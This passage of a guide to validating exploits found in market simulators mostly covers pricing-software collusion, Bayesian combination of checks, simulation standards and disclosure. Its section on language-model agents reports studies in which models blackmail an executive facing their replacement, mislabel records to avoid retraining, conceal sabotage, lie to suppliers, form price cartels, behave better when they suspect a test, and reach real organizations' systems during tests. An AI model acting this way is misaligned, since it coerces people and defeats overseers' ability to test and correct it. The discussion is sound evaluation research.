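| | Station without competitors | One of two stations adopts | Both adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software predicts demand better | Margin rises | Margin rises | Margin rises |
| The software weakens competition | No change | Little or no change | Margin rises |
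| Result | No change | No change | Margin rises by 28% |

Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, write in their own summary that the software may have softened competition. The prices don't show how it would have done so. The programs might have learned to punish price cuts, as in Calvano and colleagues' simulation, or failed to explore low prices, as the critics suggest, or they might follow rules that a person wrote. The study supports the general concern that pricing software can raise prices, but it doesn't confirm that any program learned to collude on its own.

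Uncertainty about which stations adopted the software also affects the estimated effect of adoption. Suppose headquarters' decisions raise the true adoption rate by 50 percentage points and margins by 3.6%. The effect of adoption is then 3.6/0.5, or 7.2%. If the test for breaks misses 10% of adopters and wrongly flags 10% of non-adopters, the measured rise in adoption is only 40 points, and the estimate becomes 3.6/0.4, or 9%. Such random errors would exaggerate a real effect but would not create one where none exists. It would be more serious if brands changed something else, such as their general pricing policy, when they bought the software. The lack of any effect at stations without competitors makes this less likely, though a new policy for dealing with rivals could produce the same pattern.

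### Confirming the parts of a strategy

None of these studies found that a strategy a program had learned in a simulator also succeeded in a real market. They are more useful for checking the separate steps of a written claim.

| Step | Evidence from real people or markets | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Large purchases raise the price | Records of metaorders on the Tokyo exchange | Purchases meant to attract attention |
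| Others buy because someone else is buying | Volunteers did so when some traders knew the exact value | Professionals, and markets with less certain information |
| Traders react to misleading orders | Prosecuted cases and Korean account records | The strength of the reaction in a particular market |
| The manipulator makes a profit | Korean and Taiwanese spoofers did; one laboratory program lost money on average and another did well | The profit that the manipulation itself caused |
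| Learning programs raise prices | Margins at German gas stations | How the software works, and whether it learned to do so |

A strategy works only if all its steps work in the same market at the same time, so separate evidence for each step doesn't show that the whole strategy works. If a scheme has four steps, each of which works in 80% of markets independently of the others, all four work in only 41%. The conditions that make one step easy may also make another hard. For example, a small company's stock is easy to push up, but a manipulator may not find enough buyers when it's time to sell.

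An exchange with account-level records can check for the combination directly. It can look for past occasions when one account bought as much of a stock, relative to normal trading, as the exploit requires. For each, it can measure how many shares other accounts bought afterward, how long the price stayed up, and what the first account would have received for its shares. It should make the same measurements at similar times when nobody bought on that scale, since prices sometimes keep rising for other reasons.

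## When the agent is a language model

The pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues studied began with no knowledge of business and needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on high prices. A language model has been trained on a huge amount of human writing, including accounts of cartels, fraud and blackmail, so it can propose a price-fixing deal in its first email in a simulated business. Its use of a harmful strategy is therefore not evidence that the simulator rewards that strategy, because the model may have learned it from its training text.

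An investigator has to ask whether the model would act this way outside the test, and separately whether the action would succeed there. The simulated mechanics, such as how customers respond to prices, matter mostly for the second question. The first depends on the scenario, meaning the instructions, emails and characters that researchers write. The model may be following the plot they laid out, or it may have recognized a test, so its behavior can be an artifact of the scenario even if the mechanics are perfect.

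### Blackmail in an invented company

*Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested 16 language models from several developers. Each played an email assistant at a fictional company. In the main version, its instructions were to serve American interests, a goal the company was abandoning. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the assistant that day. The assistant could send emails without approval, and nobody told it to blackmail anyone.

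The researchers then removed the conflict over goals, and finally the threat of replacement too. The table shows how often some of the models attempted blackmail, out of 100 runs per condition.

| Model | Threat and goal conflict | Threat only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% |

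This removal test shows that the models needed a motive, and that they differed in which motive was enough. But the researchers left in place the emails they had written to make blackmail look like the only way out. In those emails, colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, the rest of the board was unreachable, and his likely successors agreed with him. An obvious next test would be to add a board member who answers the assistant's emails.

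The researchers had also repeatedly revised the prompts to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 misbehave more often. This is a search over scenarios, and it inflates the best result just as a search over trading strategies does. The 96% rate for Claude Opus 4 is therefore partly due to selection. The rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 are less affected, because nobody had tuned the prompts on them.

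A low rate can mislead for the same reason. Llama 4 Maverick never attempted blackmail with the standard prompt, but did so in 12% of runs with a small addition to it. As with the attacks on Go programs, rerunning only the original version would not have revealed the weakness.

### Changing one sentence

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), includes a more tightly controlled test. A language model judge read records in which another model had refused an instruction, for example to help with mass surveillance, and had to label whether that model had complied. The correct answer was always no.

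In one version, the prompt stated that developers would use records labeled non-compliant to train future models out of such behavior, so an honest label would help remove a refusal that the judge might approve of. A second version reversed the consequence, and a third left it out. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls in the first version, 16.7% in the second and 27.8% in the third. For Claude Opus 4.8, reversing the consequence cut the rate from 74.4% to 3.3%.

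Because the records and the correct answer stayed the same, the stated consequence must have caused most of the wrong labels. Some of the others came from ambiguity about what counts as compliance. With a stricter definition, Mythos Preview's error rate in the first version fell to 6.7%, although the model then usually declined to give a label. Lynch and colleagues chose records about issues that Claude models tend to care about, so the lower error rates they found for other companies' models don't show that those models are more reliable judges in general.

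The result also matters for measurement, since researchers often use language models to score experiments like these. An investigator can withhold the purpose of the labels from the scoring model and check a sample of its labels by hand.

Lynch and colleagues also placed models in an invented AI laboratory, where the agent had to run an experiment it had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 concealed an unauthorized action in one of 20 runs, and the ten other models never did in 200 runs. Finding no cases in 20 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to 14%.

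The researchers had tuned this scenario mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Tuning alone can't explain Gemini's result, because Opus 4.5 interfered in 8 of its 20 runs and disclosed the interference every time.

### The dispute over contrived scenarios

Critics object that the blackmail scenario relies on a bizarre coincidence, since the assistant learns that it will be replaced and discovers a damaging secret just when it has no honest alternative left. The text reads like fiction, so the model may just be continuing the story. Anthropic accepts part of this criticism. It acknowledges that it forced the model to choose between failure and harm, and that putting the key facts side by side may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after the rule that a gun shown on stage must eventually be fired.

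Some critics want researchers to spell out how a test result would lead to real harm. The situation in the test would have to arise in reality, the model would have to receive similar text and respond in the same way, and its response would have to hurt someone. In the blackmail scenario, the first of these conditions is the doubtful one.

Defenders reply that the experiment was meant to show that the behavior can occur. If a model blackmails someone even once without being told to, its safety training doesn't rule blackmail out. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* supports this view but calls for a way to measure how strongly a prompt pushes a model to act on its own initiative. Researchers could then compare their invented prompts with those that businesses use.

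The defenders' claim holds, but it is narrow, because the experiment measures how the model responds to the situation and can't show how common the situation is. Suppose a model handles 100 million office sessions a year, and one in 10 million contains a similar motive, a similar secret and no way out. If the model attempted blackmail in 96% of those ten sessions, there would be about ten attempts a year. If the situation arose in one session in 10,000, there would be 9,600.

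When Anthropic published the study, it knew of no such behavior in real use. Lynch and colleagues describe a related case since then. A volunteer who helps maintain the plotting software matplotlib rejected code from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. The agent had no secret to exploit and the volunteer was not about to shut it down, so the case doesn't confirm the blackmail scenario as written. It does suggest that the underlying weakness, a tendency to coerce someone who blocks a goal, exists outside tests and can take a more ordinary form.

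### Simulated shops and real ones

Simulated businesses leave the model more freedom than the blackmail scenario. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has a model run a simulated vending machine for a year and scores it on its final bank balance. The model starts with $500, and it finds suppliers and negotiates by email. In the Vending-Bench Arena version, several models run competing machines at the same location and can write to one another.

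Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports six solo runs for each of these three models and four arena games between them. All three lied to suppliers. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model at the time, or if the model's reasoning showed it had made the number up on purpose. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the invented price.

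The email would be just as false if a real supplier received it, so whether the model lied depends little on the simulator's realism. Realism matters much more to whether the lie would work, since a real supplier might know the going rate or ask to see an invoice.

Unlike programs that learn only from their score, language models behave very differently from one another in the same simulator. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. The two faced different opponents, so the comparison isn't exact. But Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that when Claude Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the same games, it was the only model to start price collusion. An agreement doesn't guarantee high prices, though. According to Vending Times' *AI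 models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its competitors but soon sold below it.

Misconduct didn't reliably earn more either. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception by that model and lower earnings than before. But GPT-6 Astra also never lied, and it had the highest average balance, $15,515. Seeing a model lie in this simulator is therefore not enough to conclude that lying is the best strategy there.

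Anthropic and Andon Labs also let Claude run a small real shop in an office. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* reports that Claude performed much worse there than in the simulation. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, attributed this mainly to the human customers, who could talk to the agent and created strange situations, whereas the simulated customers were other AI programs. According to Futurism, Andon Labs then used its experience with real machines to make the second version of the simulation messier, for instance by adding suppliers who try to exploit the agent. By the summer of 2026, the office shop was profitable, according to Lynch and colleagues.

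In December 2026, Andon Labs began a harder test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models invent businesses and run them with real money. The 15 businesses displayed at the start had made 12 sales in total, and each had lost between $18 and $503. Inventing a business is a different task from running a vending machine, and these businesses were new, so their losses don't measure the error in the simulated shop.

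These comparisons concern earnings, not honesty. To find out whether a model that lies to simulated suppliers also lies to real ones, an investigator could apply Andon Labs' definition of a lie to the emails the same model sends when it runs a real shop.

### Models that recognize the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. In one of its blackmail experiments, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or in real use. Across 500 runs, the model said it was in an evaluation in 64.8% and said the situation was real in 21.4%. It attempted blackmail in 6.5% of the runs where it said it was being evaluated and in 55.1% of those where it said the situation was real.

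The question itself had a large effect. Even if the model attempted blackmail in every run where it reached no conclusion, the overall rate would be at most 30%, compared with 86% or more in the standard versions of the scenario.

The model decided for itself whether to call the situation real, and a model already inclined toward blackmail may also be inclined to say that it is. The gap between 6.5% and 55.1% therefore doesn't prove that belief caused the behavior. The model's written reasoning also may not reflect how it reached its decision. Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which researchers change the model's belief themselves. Lynch and colleagues report that suppressing the internal signs of test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. This supports a suspicion that Fortune (2025) attributes to the outside evaluator Apollo Research,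 which could not rule out that the same model's low deception rates came partly from recognizing the tests.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried a simpler method: adding a line to the prompt stating that the task was part of a benchmark that measures agents' behavior. The task was a trap that offered a tempting way to cheat.

| Model and behavior | When a test seemed more likely | When a test seemed less likely |
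|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, blackmail | 6.5% | 55.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, blackmail | 0% | about 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, cheating | 7% | 34% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, cheating | 53% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, concealed sabotage | 7 of 12 runs | 4 of 8 runs |

In the first three rows, the model behaved better when a test seemed more likely, so a test it recognizes would understate the danger. The differences in the last two rows are too small to show an effect. The results for Fable 5.2 are tentative and come from one task. The added line mentioned that behavior was being measured, so it may also have worked as a hint to behave well. A line that identifies the task as a test of speed would be a useful control.

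Recognizing a test might also make a model behave worse. In the fictional AI laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro concealed sabotage far more often than any other model, and it also suspected a test most often, in 12 of 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues can't rule out a connection. A model that thinks nobody can get hurt may treat the scenario as a game, and the test would then overstate the danger. But Gemini concealed its sabotage almost as often in runs where it didn't mention a test, so this explanation still needs testing.

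A model's suspicion that it is being tested can even affect its earnings. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026), in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 remembered the research paper behind the vending test, including that each product has a reference price and a set sensitivity to price changes. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a setup and that customer complaints were exam questions. It placed only small orders, missed wholesale discounts and ranked 12th. Publishing a scenario helps other researchers check it, but also lets later models learn about it in training.

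Models' recognition of tests seems to be a growing problem. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic's reviewers linked test recognition to a concrete choice in 43% of audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. An investigator needs to know whether those choices became better or worse, but Anthropic did not report this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

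### When a test has real effects

A simulated pump and dump can't cost a real investor anything, but tests of language-model agents aren't always so well contained, because the agents use ordinary software and may be able to reach the internet. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing*). OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents a week earlier, according to *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (ABC News, 2026). OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute reported further cases in August (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*).

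*Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (Simmons, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed failures of the testing environment. Those failures may explain how the models reached other organizations' systems, but the organizations were real whatever the models believed about them. If a model behaves worse because it assumes that everyone around it is simulated, a faulty boundary between the test environment and outside systems puts real people at risk. Investigators should therefore test the boundary before they test the agent, and review any outside connections after each run.

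### Adapting the earlier checks

Most of the checks for simulated markets still apply to language models, though several need a new form.

| Check in a simulated market | Form for a language model |
|---|---|
| Write down what each step assumes | Also list the sentences that supply the motive, the means and the lack of alternatives |
| Rerun with new random numbers | Repeat the same prompt, then reword it without changing the facts |
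| Remove one assumption | Delete or reverse one sentence, or add an honest way out |
| Retrain the agent after a change | Search again for a prompt that produces the behavior |
| Compare with real price statistics | Compare the scenario with records of real use |
| Repeat in a second simulator | Ask another team to write a different scenario with the same motive and opportunity |

Rewording needs care because a new sentence can change the facts and also make the text look more or less like a test. The investigator can measure both effects by asking the model, in separate runs, how likely each version is to be a test.

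People can judge a scenario's realism too. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), 100 participants, five per scenario, rated the realism of invented scenarios at an average of 4.10 out of 5. Such ratings are an easy way to remove absurd scenarios, but a scenario that convinces five readers may still contain a phrase that the model associates with tests.

For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute compared records of its own staff using Claude Code, an agent that writes software, with records from scenarios that gave models an opportunity to sabotage research. It measured how often models mentioned a test unprompted, and how well they could tell the two kinds of record apart when asked. Nagy and colleagues used a similar test for order books, but had to train a separate network to spot the simulated ones. A language model can do this itself, and the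 test should measure the model's own ability to tell the difference.

If the model can only guess which records are real, it probably did not act as it did because it recognized the test. But the staff's records reflect ordinary work at one institute, which rarely gives an agent both a reason to sabotage a project and a chance to do it. The comparison can show that the files, tools and requests look real, but researchers still invented the temptation to sabotage.

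## Combining the checks into a verdict

Several checks often give conflicting results, none of them conclusive. To combine them, an investigator needs to estimate how much more often real vulnerabilities pass each check than artifacts do. This number is called the likelihood ratio. If 80% of real vulnerabilities and 30% of artifacts pass a check, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 80/30, or about 2.7.

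A check that real vulnerabilities and simulator artifacts pass equally often has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it provides no evidence, however hard it is to pass. This is why ordinary price statistics could not distinguish market A from market B.

### A worked example

Suppose an investigator starts with a 30% chance that an exploit is real as found. The exploit then recurs in a second simulator, as 80% of real vulnerabilities and 30% of artifacts would. The simulator's reaction to the exploit's orders then passes an intervention test, which happens for 70% of real vulnerabilities and 20% of artifacts. These percentages are invented. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 such exploits.

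| | Real | Artifacts | Chance that the exploit is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the checks | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Recur in the second simulator | 240 | 210 | 53% |
| Also pass the intervention test | 168 | 42 | 80% |

The calculation is shorter with odds, which compare the chance that the exploit is real with the chance that it isn't. The investigator multiplies the starting odds by each likelihood ratio:

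3/7 × 80/30 × 70/20 = 4.

Odds of 4 to 1 are the same as a probability of 80%.

Failed checks count too. If the exploit had failed the intervention test, the ratio would have been 30/80, because 30% of real vulnerabilities fail it and 80% of artifacts do. This would have exactly canceled the evidence from the second simulator and returned the probability to 30%. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (2013) credits the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce with noticing in 1878 that the logarithms of these ratios add up. He called the logarithm the "weight of evidence". Here the weight is +0.98 for passing the second simulator check and −0.98 for failing the intervention test.

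The investigator needs to calculate the chance that the exploit would work in the real system separately from the chance that it points to a real weakness that would take another form, because the same result can lower one and raise the other.

### When the checks are not independent

Suppose the second simulator uses the same rule for trend followers as the first, and this rule is the investigator's main reason for doubt. Artifacts would then recur much more often, say 75% of the time, so 525 of the 700 artifacts would recur instead of 210. Recurrence in the second simulator would raise the probability that the vulnerability is real only from 30% to 31%. After the intervention test, that probability would be about 62% instead of 80%.

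The two checks can also depend on each other. *Evidential Confirmation as Transformed Probability* (2013) points out that multiplying likelihood ratios assumes independence both among cases where the hypothesis is true and among cases where it is false. Artifacts that recur in a second simulator might pass the intervention test more often than other artifacts, perhaps because both simulators learned from the same order records. If 40% of them passed it instead of 20%, the final probability would be 67%.

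Arguments that share an assumption cause the same problem. Suppose ten arguments for an exploit all assume that real traders chase rising prices, which has a 60% chance of being true. Each argument also needs an assumption of its own, which has a 50% chance of being true, so each has a 30% chance of being sound. If the ten arguments were independent, the chance that at least one was sound would be 97%. Because they share an assumption, it can't exceed 60%. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) therefore recommends tracking which uncertain premises each argument uses, since reducing each argument to a single probability loses this information.

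### Where the rates could come from

The best way to test the checks would be to run them on exploits already known to be real vulnerabilities or artifacts. To get artifacts, researchers could plant errors in a simulator, such as permanent square-root impact or a market maker with unlimited money, let an optimizer exploit them, and count how many of the resulting strategies pass each check. But planted errors may be cruder than accidental ones and easier to catch. Real vulnerabilities are harder to collect, because court files cover only the spoofers who were caught.

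A small collection of known artifacts would leave a lot of uncertainty. If three of ten recurred in the second simulator, the estimated rate would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 65%. In the worked example, the ends of that interval give final probabilities of 95% and 65%, respectively.

The market studies in earlier sections don't measure these rates. The closest measurements come from small tests on cars, drones and rovers. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for benchmarks that run the same driving tests in simulation and in reality and report all four combinations of pass and fail. They also want results from routine tests reported separately from those near the pass mark. Pooling existing results would be difficult, since 188 of the 235 studies they reviewed reported no public code, data or other material.

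Until someone measures the rates, an investigator has to estimate them and show how much the answer depends on the estimates. The starting probability is just as uncertain. With the same two passes, a starting probability of 10% rises to 51%, and one of 50% rises to 90%. The best guide to the starting probability is how often earlier exploits from the same simulator proved real. If the search was unusually heavy and the simulator is prone to rare, large errors, the investigator should start with a lower probability.

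### Deciding whether to act

An exchange doesn't need to be sure that an exploit is real before defending against it. If p is the probability that the exploit is real, H the harm it would do if nobody stopped it, r the share of that harm a defense would prevent, and C the cost of the defense, then the defense is worth its cost when

p · r · H > C.

H should allow for the chance that nobody ever uses the exploit, and C should include the trouble caused to honest traders. The table compares two invented cases.

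| | New alert for suspicious orders | Change to the trading rules |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the exploit is real | 20% | 80% |
| Harm if it is real | $20 million | $6 million |
| Share of harm prevented | 90% | 90% |
| Expected harm prevented | $3.6 million | $4.3 million |
| Cost of the defense | $1 million | $5 million |
| Lowest probability that justifies the defense | 6% | 93% |

The exchange should add the alert even though the exploit is probably an artifact. The other exploit is probably real, but the exchange should still not change its trading rules.

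The same arithmetic shows whether another check is worth running before acting. If the exploit in the first case failed the intervention test, the probability that it is real would drop from 20% to 9%. That would still justify the alert, so the exchange has no reason to wait for the result.

Suppose instead that a defense costs $3 million and would prevent all of a $10 million harm, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is above 30%. At 20%, the exchange would do nothing and lose $2 million on average. The intervention test has a 30% chance of a pass, which would raise the probability to 47% and justify the defense. After a failure, the exchange would do nothing and face a 9% chance of the harm. Testing first lowers the average cost to $1.5 million, so the test is worth up to $500,000, minus any harm done while the exchange waits.

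### Official standards for simulation evidence

Official standards also tie the amount of evidence to the decision. ASME's *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), known as V&V 40, is the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' standard for medical device models. It holds that a model's credibility should match how heavily the decision relies on it and how bad a wrong decision would be. The 2018 edition, still the most recent, leaves the choice of tests to engineering judgment and gives no method for calculating credibility. ASME's *VVUQ 40.1* (2026) adds a worked example about finding the worst-case size of a knee implant part for fatigue testing.

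An annex to UN Regulation 171, which covers driver-assistance systems, recommends judging the credibility of simulation tools for virtual vehicle tests by their fitness for the intended purpose (2024 text, EUR-Lex). It includes an example grid that compares the consequences of a decision with the simulation's influence on it, to help decide which tools need a full assessment. Manufacturers should also estimate the uncertainty in the simulated results and add safety margins to match.

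In June 2026, a UN forum adopted rules for fully automated vehicles, including the new Regulation 185. Virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists an amendment to a companion text that would make manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain (*Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139*, 2026). UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote, but Foretellix, which sells testing software, gives January 2027 for Regulation 185 in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*.

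The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies on April 17, replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance for US banks. It warns that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds risk. This matters if a bank built a simulator to estimate trading costs and now uses it to look for manipulation. The guidance also advises banks to consider the combined risk from models that share assumptions, data or methods, and to have independent experts challenge each model. It is not binding and excludes generative and agentic AI. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the agencies plan to request information on AI models, including those two kinds.

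None of these provisions gives a procedure for judging a strategy that an adversarial search found in a simulator, though the UN rules come closest. Regulation 171's annex recommends exploring a simulator's inputs widely enough to find combinations that produce unrealistic behavior. An optimizer does much the same by accident, so a collection of learned exploits could help a manufacturer meet this recommendation. Foretellix quotes Regulation 185 as requiring suitable techniques to explore the range of test conditions. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a text that lets assessors vary a manufacturer's scenarios, as long as the variations suit the toolchain's abilities and limitations. These rules help find failures and simulator errors, but they include no method for discounting a result because a search selected it.

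*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) compares five credibility frameworks and finds that they rely largely on what suppliers report about their own models. It adds that all five assess single models, and that how to extend them to a simulation built from several models is still unsolved. A market simulator often combines separate models of an exchange, several kinds of trader and a stock's underlying value. Each model can look credible while the combination reacts wrongly to a large order.

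To apply these standards to a learned exploit, an investigator should define the simulator's intended use narrowly enough to test. "Studying market behavior" is too broad, but "predicting how many shares other traders buy after one account buys 50,000 in a day" can be tested and covers the step the exploit depends on.

### A one-page report

The form below contains an invented example based on market B and the probabilities above.

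| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | A trader can buy 50,000 shares in a day and sell them at a profit to traders who follow the price up |
| Assumptions | Followers buy at least 20,000 shares; the price falls back by no more than $2 before they arrive; they arrive before the trader sells |
| Search | One million strategies, in version 3 of the simulator |
| Checks passed | Second simulator: profitable in 17 of 20 runs. Intervention test: reaction within the range chosen in advance |
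| Checks failed | Price statistics: too little trading at the open. The strategy doesn't trade then, so the probability is unchanged |
| Checks not run | Account records, which only the exchange has; a laboratory market, which would cost too much |
| Who ran the checks | The team that ran the search |
| Probability | 80%, starting from 30%; 62% if both simulators share a faulty rule for followers |
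| What would change it | Records of how much other accounts bought after similar purchases. If they usually bought far fewer than 20,000 shares, the scheme would lose money |

Listing the starting probability separately lets readers who disagree with it substitute their own. The simulator's version matters because an update may remove the error that made an exploit work or introduce a new error. For the same reason, Regulation 171's annex recommends that manufacturers be able to trace every result to the tool versions that produced it.

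The form should give a reason for each check not run. A missing result normally leaves the probability unchanged, but should lower it if the investigator skipped the check because the exploit seemed likely to fail. The investigator should also fill in the claim and the assumptions before running the checks, because a claim is easy to reword afterward to fit whichever checks passed.

### Telling an exchange or regulator first

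Publishing a real exploit can help manipulators use it before anyone has fixed the weakness. Software security researchers commonly handle this problem by reporting a flaw privately and agreeing on a publication date. An investigator should consider doing the same if the exploit targets a particular exchange or product, could still work there, and includes details that a manipulator would not already have. A general finding, such as that spoofing can be profitable when other traders react to waiting orders, rarely needs a delay because court cases have already made it public.

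A private report is justified at a much lower probability that the exploit is real than a costly defense is. Suppose reading a report takes $5,000 of an exchange's staff time, and a timely warning about a real exploit would prevent $1 million of harm. A 0.5% chance that the exploit is real is then enough to justify the report. But an exchange that receives hundreds of weak reports may stop reading them carefully, so the investigator should run the quick checks first and include the completed form.

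A private report can also produce better evidence because the exchange can search its own account records, so the investigator should ask for the specific measurement listed under "What would change it". The exchange may not be free to share its customers' records, but it can report the result of the search.

Investigators should usually report a weakness in an exchange's own rules or software to that exchange first. If the exploit involves trading on several exchanges, it is better to report it to a regulator, since each exchange might not see all the orders. Investigators should also go to the regulator if the exchange doesn't respond, or if it might be reluctant to act because it earns fees from the trading.

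Delaying publication is also risky, because anyone with a similar simulator may find the same strategy, and other exchanges can't protect themselves against a weakness they haven't heard about. A fixed publication date limits these risks and gives the exchange a reason to act. If the weakness still exists on that date, the investigator can publish the general mechanism and the results of the checks, and withhold the trained agent, the exact orders and the settings that make them profitable.

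If the exploit turns out to be an artifact, researchers should tell the simulator's developers first. Others may be using the same simulator to train trading programs or test market rules, and the error could affect their results too.
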